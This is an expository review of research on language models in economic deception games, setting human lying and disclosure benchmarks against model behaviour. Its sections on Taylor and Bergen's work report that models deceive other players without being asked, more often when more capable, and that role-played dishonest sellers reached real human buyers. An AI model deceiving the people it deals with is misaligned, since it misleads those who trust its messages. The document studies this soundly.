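# How faithfully language models simulate human deception and honesty in strategic games

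## What it means for a language model to play or simulate a game

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since about 2022, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tested such models in experiments that their fields first designed for people. Some of these experiments are games in which a player can earn more by lying, breaking a promise or keeping quiet. A game is any situation in which what one player earns depends on what the others do as well. The researcher describes the rules in writing, the model replies with a message or a choice, and the researcher compares the reply with what human subjects did under the same rules. The model's fidelity is how closely its choices match theirs.

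Some social scientists hope to use language models as a cheap substitute for human subjects, while people who work on AI safety want to know whether a model will mislead those it deals with. Both groups read the same tables of lying rates, and it is easy to mistake evidence about how well a model simulates people for evidence about whether it will itself deceive others, or vice versa.

### A game with two options

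In *Deception* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy reported an experiment with a small two-player game, which Sutter later reran in Germany for *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2007). The players are a sender and a receiver, and there are two options. Option A pays the sender 5 and the receiver 6, while option B pays the sender 6 and the receiver 5. Only the sender sees these payoffs. The sender picks one of two ready-made messages, either that A will earn the receiver more than B or that B will earn the receiver more than A. The receiver reads the message and picks an option, which determines what both players are paid. Afterwards the receiver learns only what the chosen option paid, and so never finds out whether the message was true. Messages like these, which cost nothing, bind no one and cannot be checked, are called cheap talk.

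The best choice for a sender who cares only about money depends on how likely the receiver is to follow the message. If the receiver follows it with probability *q*, a lie earns the sender 6*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 + *q*, on average, and the truth earns 6 − *q*. Lying is the sender's best response, meaning the choice that pays most given what the other player does, whenever *q* is above one half.

A receiver who knows that the two players' interests conflict can make the same calculation. If the sender lies with probability *p*, following the message earns 6 − *p* and doing the opposite earns 5 + *p*, so following is better only when *p* is below one half. A sender who always lies is as informative as one who never does, since the receiver can reverse the message. When both probabilities are one half, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, which makes the pair of strategies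 an equilibrium. The message then carries no information, which game theorists call babbling. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) state that every cheap talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that there is no other kind when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. When interests overlap a little, talk can be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that cheap talk is never credible.

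Unlike the receiver in that calculation, Gneezy's receivers did not know whether their interests and the sender's were opposed, as Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) stress in *Deception*. Trust is sensible for someone who knows so little, and about 80% of them followed the message. A lie therefore earns the sender 5.80 on average and the truth 5.20, so a sender who wanted only money would always lie. At these stakes, 36% of the human senders lied.

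A model's lying rate in this game can therefore be compared with several benchmarks: 100% for a money-maximiser who faces trusting receivers, 50% for the equilibrium against a receiver who understands the conflict, 36% for Gneezy's subjects, and 0% for someone who will not lie. The rate means little unless we specify which benchmark the model should be close to.

### Playing, imitating and predicting

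Put a language model in the sender's seat and there are three quite different things one might be asking of it.

A language model can play a game as itself, as in Taylor and Bergen's *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025). In the prompt, they tell the model that it is playing a game for points, list the points for each combination of choices, and ask for a choice and a message to the other player. They do not mention human subjects or ask the model to deceive.

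A language model can imitate a person playing the game. The prompt describes a character, such as a socialist or someone who cares only about fairness between the players. The model answers as that character, and the researcher uses the answer as a guess at what such a person would do.

A language model can also predict what a particular human chose. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) gave models the record of a real game up to the moment when a human had to decide. They took the probabilities each model assigned to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", rescaled them to sum to one, and compared them with what the person did, across 10,050 human decisions. The models generated no text. In one of the games, a seller sees whether a product is good and sends a message to a buyer each round, and the model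 has to predict whether the human buyer will buy.

The same false message means something different in each case. Suppose the output is "option B will earn you more", which is false. If the model is playing as itself, the lie shows how the model behaves when a false message earns it more. If it is imitating a sender in Gneezy's laboratory, the lie belongs to the character and may be the right answer, just as a model playing a dishonest salesman would fail at the task if it admitted that the car's gearbox was faulty. If the model is predicting, it is estimating how likely a human sender is to have lied, and an estimate of, say, 40% can be very inaccurate without being dishonest.

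Shapira and colleagues stress the difference between playing a game well and predicting how people will play it. People systematically depart from equilibrium, so a model that reasoned its way to perfect play would predict their choices poorly. Conversely, a model can be excellent at predicting who will lie without ever lying itself.

These distinctions are harder to draw when a model imitates a player, partly because the other player may be a real person. In three of the four groups of games in that study, the human participants had played against language models, behind an interface that showed only a name such as "Alice". If one of those models had been playing a dishonest seller, its lie would have been part of a role but would still have reached a person who did not know about the role.

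Many prompts also leave unclear whose choice the model should give. The answer to "you are the sender, which message do you send?" could be the model's own choice or a typical person's. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, finds three interpretations in the literature: the model as one representative person, as a random draw from the whole population, and as a collection of identities that a prompt can call up. Which interpretation one adopts affects how one should read the results. If each answer were a random draw from humanity, a hundred answers should vary about as much as a hundred people's do, but Liang reports, from experiments by Mei and colleagues, that they vary far less.

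### What counts as deception

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone requires intending to. Nobody knows whether it is useful to attribute intentions to a language model, so a definition that required them would prevent the inquiry from starting. Taylor and Bergen therefore borrow a functional definition from research on animals, which needs no theory of the deceiver's mind. Deception occurs when a receiver acts on what a signal normally means, that meaning is false in this case, and the sender benefits from the response. For example, an angler fish benefits when it waggles a lure and a smaller fish approaches, because things that move that way are usually food but the lure is not.

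This report adopts a working definition of deception by a language model that has two conditions. First, the output must communicate the opposite of information available to the model from its prompt or training. Second, a trusting, rational recipient who acted on the output would advance the goal set in the prompt. The model "gains" only in this second sense, since it has no use for the points. In later sections, "lies" is shorthand for producing false output of this sort and implies nothing about an inner life.

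Under this definition, whether a message is deceptive depends on the situation as well as the words. One of the paper's experiments changes the order of play so that the other player chooses before the model sends its message. A false message can then no longer win the model anything, so it no longer counts as deception.

Several things that look alike in a transcript need to stay apart.

- A *false statement* is a message that contradicts what the sender knows, like the claim that B pays the receiver more. One needs only the message and the payoffs to detect it.
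- A *broken promise* concerns the sender's own future action. In the experiment of Brandts and Charness, in *Truth or Consequences*, one player announces an intended move and then may or may not make it. The announcement need not have been false when the player made it, because people change their minds. If the player has already chosen and misreports the choice, that is a false statement again.
- A *misleading truth* is a true message from a sender who expects disbelief.
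- *Silence* can mislead only through what the receiver makes of it. It matters most in verifiable disclosure, where the sender may reveal the truth or say nothing but cannot state a falsehood. A receiver who takes silence as bad news is hard to fool this way.
- A *plain error* is a false message from a sender who misread the payoffs or mixed up the options. Language models make such mistakes often enough that an experiment needs a check for them.

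Taylor and Bergen sensibly check for errors by including a version of the game in which every payoff is zero. A model that contradicts itself in that version is confused, or at least isn't doing it to earn points. When misleading does earn points, only contradictions beyond the zero-payoff rate are evidence of deception.

True messages that are meant to mislead are hard to classify. Sutter asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose, and found that many sent the true message while expecting the receiver to do the opposite. Counting them as deceivers raises the measured share of deception by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Because some of them might have told the truth simply because they thought it right, whatever the outcome, Sutter also had teams play the game and filmed their discussions. Most of the teams that sent the true message were trying to mislead. Taylor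 and Bergen's two conditions would miss all of these cases, since nothing false was communicated. Identifying such cases in a language model is also difficult, because it requires knowing what the model expected the receiver to do, and the model's answer when asked may not reflect how it chose its message.

Some lies deceive nobody. Battigalli and colleagues describe a hand in which the poker player Phil Hellmuth held a ten and a six but told his opponent afterward that he had held a ten and a jack. Hellmuth wrote that he never lies outside poker and regards this as part of bluffing, and the opponent probably didn't expect him to tell the truth. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) formally distinguishes lying from deception. Whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning, while deception depends on how the audience interprets it and damage depends on what follows.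 Most experiments with language models measure lying in Sobel's sense but report it as deception. This is tolerable when the receiver is trusting, but much less so when everyone expects bluffing.

### Base models and aligned models

"The model" can mean two things, because developers build most chat systems in two stages. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text. An aligned model is a base model trained further, usually on examples of instructions carried out well and then on human judgements of which answers are better. This second stage favours answers that people approve of, which tend to be cooperative and fair, while people in strategic games bluff and retaliate. Alignment may therefore make a model a better assistant but less accurate at simulating people. The distinction also affects what it means for a model to play "as itself". An aligned model answers in a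 fairly stable manner when someone addresses it. A base model continues whatever document it seems to be in, and it is unclear whether it has a self that could play. According to Shapira and colleagues, nearly all work that uses language models as proxies for people has used aligned ones.

### Homo silicus

The best-known argument for expecting a language model to behave like a person in an economics laboratory comes from Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Economists have long reasoned about *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues self-interest without error. They give him a budget, information and preferences, and deduce what he will do. Horton proposed giving the same things to a language model, which he called *homo silicus*, and running it to see what it does. He gave two reasons to think it would resemble people. Developers design these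 models to respond to a prompt much as a human would, and the training text is full of people working out what to buy, how to bargain and what wage to ask for.

One of his tests used a game in which a player divides money between themselves and someone else. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, chose equal splits when instructed to care only about fairness and the larger total when instructed to care about the total. Only the most capable version of GPT-3 did this; the weaker versions mostly gave the same answer whatever the prompt. Without such instructions, the model showed none of the natural variation found among human subjects.

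Economists distrust what people say and prefer to watch what they do, but a language model has learned only from what people say. This objection matters most for lying, because if people conceal their lies, it is unclear how the model would learn how often they lie. Horton replies that much of the text is people explaining how they would handle a situation, including their true intentions, and that it is not mainly a record of people lying to each other in negotiations. The current version of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, revised in February 2026, adds an example from the Book of Proverbs, in which a buyer disparages the goods and then goes off to boast of the bargain. This is good evidence that a model can learn what a strategic lie is, but much weaker evidence that it can learn how often people tell one when a single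 euro is at stake, since hardly anybody writes that down.

Simulated subjects still have clear advantages. Horton's original experiments cost about $50 in total. The revised paper collects 2,400 answers to one survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels, by running each combination of six political outlooks and four prices 100 times. It also runs a hiring experiment on 43 models. Liang adds that simulation permits experiments that would be impractical or unethical with people, and lets researchers control who the subjects are. In research on deception, one can lie to a simulated receiver ten thousand times without anyone losing money.

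Horton and colleagues compare a *homo silicus* simulation to a piece of economic theory. They say it is useful for finding ideas and planning studies, but that results about people still need to be confirmed with people. They disclose a financial interest in a company that makes software for such simulations. Liang doubts the comparison because a theory's predictions in a new setting follow from its assumptions, while there is no guarantee that a language model will behave consistently from one game to the next.

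### Likeness and honesty

Horton's project tests whether a model behaves as people do, which is a separate question from whether it is honest. In the two-option game, a model that plays as itself and never lies is honest as far as the game can show, but it simulates Gneezy's subjects poorly because its rate of lying is 36 percentage points below theirs. A model that lies 36% of the time matches their overall rate but misleads more than a third of those who trust it. Training that makes a model more honest can make it behave less like people, and training that makes it behave more like people can make it less honest.

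Telling the truth is not always a sign of honesty, because a sender may simply not have worked out that a lie would benefit it. Taylor and Bergen found that models with better scores on separate reasoning tests tended to misrepresent their choices more often, so some of the truthfulness of weaker models may only reflect a failure to see the opportunity to lie.

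## The human benchmark for lying and disclosure

People also tell the truth when a lie would earn them more, and they usually know that it would. Experimental economists have spent two decades measuring how often people do this and arguing about why. The reasons matter as much as the rates, because a model that matches the human rate of lying in one game but responds to different factors than people do will stop matching when the payoffs change.

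### Gains and harm in Gneezy's game

The 36% lying rate in Gneezy's game comes from the mildest of its three versions, which differ only in their dollar amounts. Seventy-five pairs of students played each version. Gneezy also had other students choose between A and B, with the same payoffs, for themselves and an anonymous partner, without any message being sent.

| Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied to get B | Students who chose B when no lie was needed |
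|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 36% | 66% |
| $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 17% | 42% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 52% | 90% |

Lying falls by about half when the receiver's loss rises from $1 to $10 and the sender's gain stays at $1. It triples from that lower level when the sender's gain also rises to $10.

In each version, far fewer students lied to get B than took it when they didn't have to lie, so something about the lie itself puts people off. But the figures in the last column also change with the payoffs. Many people who won't lie to gain $1 at a cost of $10 to a stranger wouldn't take that dollar honestly either, so we can't infer their attitude to lying from their restraint.

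Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, used this to reinterpret Gneezy's data. They hypothesized that there are only two kinds of people: those who never lie, and those who lie whenever they prefer the outcome of lying. If so, the share of liars among those who want B should be the same whatever the amounts. Dividing the third column of the table by the fourth gives 55%, 40% and 58%. Given the small samples, these shares are close enough that the hypothesis can't be rejected. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments and could not reject it there either. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, take the opposing view that the preference for truth varies by degrees, both between people and within one person.

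This dispute affects what counts as a good simulation. If Hurkens and Kartik are right, a 36% lying rate means that about 36% of people would always lie at those stakes and the rest never would. A model that lies at random in 36% of its runs matches that rate but doesn't behave like any of those people.

### The price of not lying

Economists usually explain honesty of this sort with a lying cost, the payoff a player will give up to avoid lying. In the simplest version, a person with lying cost *c* lies when the gain is larger than *c*. People who also care about the receiver first subtract something from the gain for the harm the lie does. People should then lie more when the gain is larger and less when the harm is greater, as Gneezy found. It is difficult to show that *c* exists at all after accounting for kindness, guilt and fear of being caught.

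In *Why do people tell the truth?*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012) designed an experiment to remove motives for honesty other than a dislike of lying. A computer shows the sender a green or a blue circle, and the sender tells a receiver which colour appeared. The sender earns €15 for announcing green and €14 for announcing blue, whatever the circle's colour. The receiver gets €10 in every case, makes no decision, and knows all this. A selfish sender would always announce green. A kind sender would do the same because the message can't hurt anybody, as would someone who hates to disappoint, because the receiver expects €10 and gets it.

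Even so, 38.76% of the 258 participants said they would announce blue when the circle was blue. These truth-tellers each gave up a euro to avoid a harmless lie, so their lying cost was at least that much. The chance of a blue circle was 25% in some sessions and 75% in others, which should have changed what receivers expected to hear, but the rate of truth-telling did not differ significantly. People who lied were more likely to believe that others would lie too. The experiment shows that a dislike of lying exists independently of its consequences, but not that this dislike is the main reason for honesty in games where the receiver has something to lose.

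### Rolling a die in private

The next design has no receiver. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die out of sight and report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a report of 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged everyone to roll several times, so they could not catch any individual lying, even by looking at the die afterward. But an honest group would claim each of the six payoffs about 16.7% of the time, so any departure from this shows how much the group lied.

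If everyone had reported honestly, about 16.7% of participants would have claimed each amount. Among the 389 first-time participants, the shares claiming zero, one, two, three, four and five francs were 6.4%, 7.2%, 11.6%, 12.6%, 27.2% and 35.0%. Presumably nobody lies to earn zero, and an honest person rolls the number that pays nothing one time in six, so we can estimate that about six times 6.4%, or 39%, were honest. We can also estimate how many people would claim five francs whatever they rolled. The share claiming five was 18.3 percentage points above the honest rate. We multiply this surplus by 6/5, because a sixth of the people who would always claim five really do roll a five, and get at most 22%.

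The surplus of fours shows that some people lied but didn't claim the full five francs. If people disliked all lies equally, anyone willing to lie would have no reason to stop at four. If they disliked larger lies more, someone who rolled zero might claim three. But the same person would claim five after rolling three, so the model adds threes from one roll but loses them from another. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi show that, in models of this kind, no payoff below five can be claimed more than a sixth of the time, but participants claimed four 27% of the time.

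They think people disguise their lies by claiming a four, which looks less suspicious than a five. When they asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, 61% did not expect too many people to claim four, so the disguise would have worked on most of them. Modesty explains little of it, because 85% of 34 students took five francs when they could take any amount from zero to five without rolling a die or lying.

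It is less clear whether people disguise their lies to look honest to others or to themselves. In one treatment, participants took their winnings from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box by the door, so that nobody could learn how much each person had claimed. Reports did not change significantly, which suggests that people want to keep a favourable view of themselves. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, ran new experiments to separate the possible motives and concluded that the two main ones are wanting to be honest and wanting others to see them as honest.

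Abeler and colleagues also combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They put every study on a scale where 0 is the average report of an entirely honest group and 1 is what a group would report if everyone claimed the maximum. The average was about 0.23, so people gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even though they faced no prospect of punishment. This is probably the best single number to start from when testing a language model, but the task needs changing first. A model has no die of its own, so the experimenter must tell it the roll, and the lie is then no longer private.

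### Talk between players who partly agree

Advisers and the people they advise usually have less opposed interests than the players in Gneezy's game. A car seller wants the buyer to overrate the car somewhat, but neither wants the buyer to rely on it for something it can't do. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much cheap talk can convey in such cases. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with the following standard form of Crawford and Sobel's model.

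The state *ω* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the sender sees it. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action *a*. The receiver wants the action to equal the state and loses (*a* − *ω*)². The sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, and loses (*a* − *ω* − *b*)².

Exact honesty can't be an equilibrium here. Suppose *b* is 0.12 and the state is 0.40, so the sender wants an action of 0.52. If receivers believed the sender's number, the sender would say 0.52. If receivers learned to subtract 0.12, the sender would say 0.64, and so on.

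Vagueness can survive where precision can't. Suppose the sender only says which of several intervals contains the state. The receiver's best action is then the midpoint of that interval. For the sender to have no reason to misreport, a sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must like the two midpoints equally. Call the boundary *t* and the lengths of the intervals below and above it *L*₁ and *L*₂. The midpoints are *t* − *L*₁/2 and *t* + *L*₂/2, and the sender wants *t* + *b*. The two midpoints are equally far from this target when

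*b* + *L*₁/2 = *L*₂/2 − *b*, which gives *L*₂ = *L*₁ + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Messages about low states can be fairly precise, because a sender who admits to a low state is speaking against their own interest, while claims of a high state have to stay vague. With *N* intervals the lengths must add up to 1, so the first has length

*L*₁ = (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)) / *N*,

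and *N* intervals are possible only if this is positive. The largest possible *N* is −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number.

For *b* = 0.12 the expression comes to 1.60, which rounds up to two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. The sender in effect says "low" below 0.26 and "high" above it, and the receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses. A sender at 0.20 wants 0.32 and so prefers to say "low", while a sender at 0.30 wants 0.42 and prefers "high". Three intervals are impossible because the first would have negative length. With a bias of 0.01 there can be up to seven intervals, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the only equilibrium is babbling.

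The two messages still help both players. With no information, the receiver's average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, and the two messages cut it to about 0.035. The sender's average loss is the receiver's plus *b*², so it falls by the same amount. The sender would do best by committing in advance to tell the exact truth, which would bring their loss down to 0.014, but cheap talk doesn't allow such a commitment. Lying carries no penalty in this model, and the messages are vague only because the receiver would not believe more precise ones.

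In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) tested a version of this game in the laboratory. Senders saw a secret number and sent a message about it, and the experimenters varied how far the sender's preferred action lay above the receiver's. The messages became less informative as interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But senders conveyed more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Other laboratories have repeatedly found this over-communication. It is measured against the most informative equilibrium because a sender who conveys less may be playing one of the other equilibria.

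Lying costs would explain it, since they would lead some senders to report the truth against their interest. Cai and Wang favoured another explanation, level-k reasoning, in which each player best-responds to someone who thinks one step less than they do. The simplest sender tells the truth. The next exaggerates, expecting the receiver to believe the message, and a receiver who thinks one step further discounts the exaggeration. People stop after a step or two, which prevents the endless escalation that would destroy precise communication.

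The two explanations have different implications for honesty. A sender who always reports the state plus 0.12 lies every time, yet a receiver who subtracts 0.12 learns the state exactly. Over-communication measures how much information senders transmit, so a group that consistently exaggerates can score as highly as one that tells the truth. A model may therefore match humans on lying rate but not on information transmitted, or the reverse.

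Concern for the receiver may also explain why some senders are honest. In *Do Liars Believe?*, 60% of senders sent a favourable message when the truth was unfavourable, and 67% of the receivers of a favourable message invested. The experimenters also measured players' beliefs and how much they cared about other people's earnings, and found that this concern could account for some of the honest senders. This is compatible with the circle experiment, since people can dislike both lying and doing harm. Receivers are less predictable. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, cite studies in which receivers trusted biased senders too much and others in which they discounted messages too heavily.

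### Why silence ought to give the sender away

In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, a restaurant may post its true hygiene grade or post nothing. Economic theory predicts that nearly everyone will disclose, which is a much stronger prediction than it makes about cheap talk.

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and the seller wants the buyer to think it is as high as possible. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by disclosing. The remaining qualities, 1, 2 and 3, average 2, so the seller with a 3 discloses too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the seller with a 2 also discloses. Only the seller with a 1 stays silent, and buyers correctly take silence to mean the worst quality. Economists call this process unravelling. It appeals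 to regulators because it suggests that they need only forbid false claims and make disclosure cheap for sellers to reveal quality voluntarily.

The theory that sellers will voluntarily disclose what they know depends on every buyer correctly interpreting missing information. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 subjects at Harvard. In each of 45 rounds, the sender either truthfully reported a secret number from 1 to 5 or left the message blank, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, and both knew this. The instructions explained that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

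Senders reported the 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and the 3s more than 80% of the time, roughly as the theory predicts. But they reported only 44.5% of the 2s, where the theory predicts 100%. They reported 11.0% of the 1s, for which any rate is consistent with the theory.

Receivers' guesses after silence caused the stall. In sessions where subjects never learned the true number, those guesses averaged 2.24 when people kept the same role throughout and 2.28 when they switched. A sender who reports a 2 gets a guess of about 2, so a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent. When asked, senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and they sensibly withheld their 2s.

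Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, and most fell near one of two extremes that the average guess obscures. They either inferred that a silent sender had a low number or inferred almost nothing from the silence. Confusion or generosity explains some of the error, because receivers guessed slightly too high even when they could see a reported 1 or 2, but these errors were too small to account for the guesses after silence. The same population was shrewd as senders and naive as receivers, even in the sessions where people switched roles. Reasoning about why someone stayed silent seems to be harder than deciding whether to disclose a number.

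This changed when subjects learned the true number after every round. The average guess when the sender stayed silent fell to 1.90, so a sender with a 2 now gained by reporting it, and over the rounds senders moved towards disclosing everything but the worst number. Without feedback, people who kept the same role showed no significant improvement over 45 rounds. People buying a house or a used car are in roughly the same position, because they buy rarely and learn the truth late, if at all.

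Jin and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on having only five numbers. With ten numbers, senders reported 41.2% of the 3s, close to the rate for 2s in the main sessions. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, while the true average was 2.62. Outside the laboratory, many restaurants likewise did not post their grades until they had to, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

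### Which numbers carry over to other settings

A researcher scoring a model against people has to decide how much weight to give each of these figures. The patterns have held up well. In groups of people, some are honest even when lying would benefit them, some lie as much as they can, and some lie a little. People convey more information than cheap talk theory allows, though less as interests diverge. They disclose good news and withhold bad news, and receivers who get no feedback treat silence with too little suspicion. A model that reversed any of these patterns would be a poor simulation of people in general.

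The exact rates are much less certain, partly because of sampling error. With 75 senders, a measured lying rate of 36% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The die-roll study ran its baseline task alongside several different treatments, so several groups did exactly the same thing. In one group of 79 people, 2.5% claimed zero francs; in another of 80, 8.75% did. Multiplying by six gives estimates of 15% honest people in the first group and 53% in the second, although both groups came from the same university city and had the same instructions. It would be hard to say that a model had failed if its result fell anywhere between those figures.

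Rates of lying also depend heavily on the game. In *Information Asymmetry and Deception*, a player who receives an investment privately knows how much it will be multiplied and can send the investor a message about this. In that game, 66% of the messages were false, including some that understated the multiplier, and almost half of the investors believed the message they received. Averaging this 66% with Gneezy's 36% would not give a meaningful human rate of lying.

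Higher stakes increased lying in some experiments but not in others. Gneezy's senders lied three times as often when their gain rose from $1 to $10. In the die-roll studies that Abeler and colleagues collected, stakes ranged from a few cents to about $50 and made almost no difference, and tripling the payoffs in Zurich did not change the pattern of honesty, full lying and partial lying. The idea that some people never lie, while others lie whenever they prefer the result, partly reconciles these findings. Almost everyone who rolls a die already prefers more money to less, so raising the stakes doesn't change which outcome they want. In Gneezy's game, a larger gain can change that preference because it has to outweigh the loss to another person. A simulation should therefore respond to stakes when a lie would leave somebody worse off, and hardly at all when it wouldn't. This is a harder test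 than matching any single lying rate, and a model is less likely to pass it by luck.

People also lied more when they repeated the die-roll experiment. Of the 111 who took part twice, 52% claimed four or five francs the first time and 77% the second. The estimated share of honest people was 27% the second time, and the share of maximal liars rose to 42%. Nearly all the human figures that researchers compare with language models come from people who were new to the task. A model trained on hundreds of papers about the task is not obviously new to it, so it is unclear whether it should resemble first-time or repeat participants.

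Lying also varies by country. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, gave a die-roll task to students in 23 countries and found more lying where corruption, tax evasion and political fraud were more common. The Zurich, Madrid and Harvard benchmarks come from students in rich countries, so a model that matches them resembles a fairly narrow group of people.

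## Choosing the model and its role

After choosing a human benchmark, a researcher must choose a model and write a prompt, and either choice can change how human the model looks. The largest comparison of base and aligned models in strategic games is the prediction study by Shapira and colleagues, which covers 120 pairs of openly available models. Each pair has a base model and an aligned model from the same organisation, so most of the difference between the two should come from alignment training.

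### Base models win once there is a history

The 10,050 human decisions come from four families of games. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In negotiation, they haggle over the price of an item. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes products of varying quality to a buyer over 20 rounds. The last family consists of two standard games, each played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

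The researchers correlated each model's predicted probabilities with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or if both correlations were below 0.3. Base models won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. The table lists base-model wins first, and the number of qualifying pairs varies by column.

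| Game | All rounds | First round only | Second round onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 to 13 | – | – |

Aligned models win in the first round, before the players have any history with each other, and in games that people play only once. On 2,416 one-shot games, with about 93,000 human decisions, aligned models won 57 of 71 comparisons and came out ahead in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between lotteries, which involve no other player.

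The ratio of almost ten to one in the repeated games depends partly on which pairs are counted. The 120 pairs and four families gave 480 possible comparisons, and fewer than half passed the filters. Without filters, the base models still did better in 380 of the 480. Their advantage also varied in size, with a median gap in correlation of 0.22 to 0.36 in bargaining, depending on model size, but only 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated matrix games.

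A model can predict people better than an aligned model does and still not predict them well. Hardly any model reached a correlation of 0.5 in any family of games, and none reached 0.4 in persuasion games. These correlations are modest, even though a perfect forecaster would also fall short of 1 because each outcome is a single yes or no.

### The wording of the prompt

Aligned models normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, while base models receive plain text. This difference could have caused the result, so Shapira and colleagues also gave both models in each pair the same input. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which the base models had never been trained on.

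The researchers then changed the wording. Some prompts told the model to predict what a participant had decided. Others described the player as inexperienced, expert, fair-minded, selfish or guided by gut feeling. Across the ten wordings that produced usable results, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 100 to 6 even with the selfish persona, which might have helped aligned models most if their problem was excessive niceness. These tests covered only bargaining and negotiation. Because both models in a pair received the same persona, the results show that personas did not close the gap, but not whether they improved both models' predictions.

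Base models are more sensitive to prompt layout. They needed a prompt that ended partway through a structured record, with a blank where the decision should go. When the prompt ended with something like "Answer:" instead, the total probability assigned to the allowed answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. Someone who tries a base model with an ordinary question may wrongly conclude that it can't simulate people at all.

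### The humans were buyers

In the persuasion games, every human participant was a buyer, so only the language models that played the sellers could lie about quality. The study therefore doesn't show that base models lie as people do, or even that they can predict when a person will lie.

Base models seem to be better at predicting whether human buyers will trust a seller who has information they lack and a record they can check. Base models won 14.5 to 1 when the seller knew the product's quality, but only 2.3 to 1 when the seller didn't know it and so couldn't lie about it.

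### Approval as an explanation

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern as a normative bias: alignment teaches a model what people endorse instead of what they do. A common form of alignment training raises the scores that human raters give the model's answers while keeping the model close to its base version. In theory, its best solution is

π\*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β),

where π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability of answer *x*, *r*(*x*) is the raters' score for it, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

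Suppose a base model gives a cheated player a 60% chance of forgiving and a 40% chance of retaliating. If raters score forgiveness one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by *e*², or about 7.4. The aligned model then predicts forgiveness 92% of the time. If people actually retaliate 40% of the time, the base model's forecast was accurate, and the aligned model's 8% is far too low. The same shift in odds does little harm in a game where nearly everyone already does what raters prefer.

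Aligned models did better than base models in one-shot games, which counts against the idea that alignment simply damages what a model knows, since that damage should show up everywhere. But the explanation uses "normative" in two senses. Raters approve of cooperation and fairness, while the evidence from one-shot games concerns what game theory prescribes. Aligned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. The two senses can conflict, as in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is for both players to defect rather than cooperate.

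For lying, the two meanings lead to opposite predictions. In Gneezy's game, a model that leans towards what raters approve of should tell the truth, while one that leans towards the best strategy against trusting receivers should always lie. We can't tell from Shapira and colleagues' data which behaviour to expect.

Alternatively, base models may make better use of a player's earlier choices. They are trained only to continue documents, and after the first round the prompt contains a partial record of how the player behaves. This would also produce the switch after round one, even if approval played no role. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from using the history, from modelling the opponent, or from the novelty of the situations that repeated play creates.

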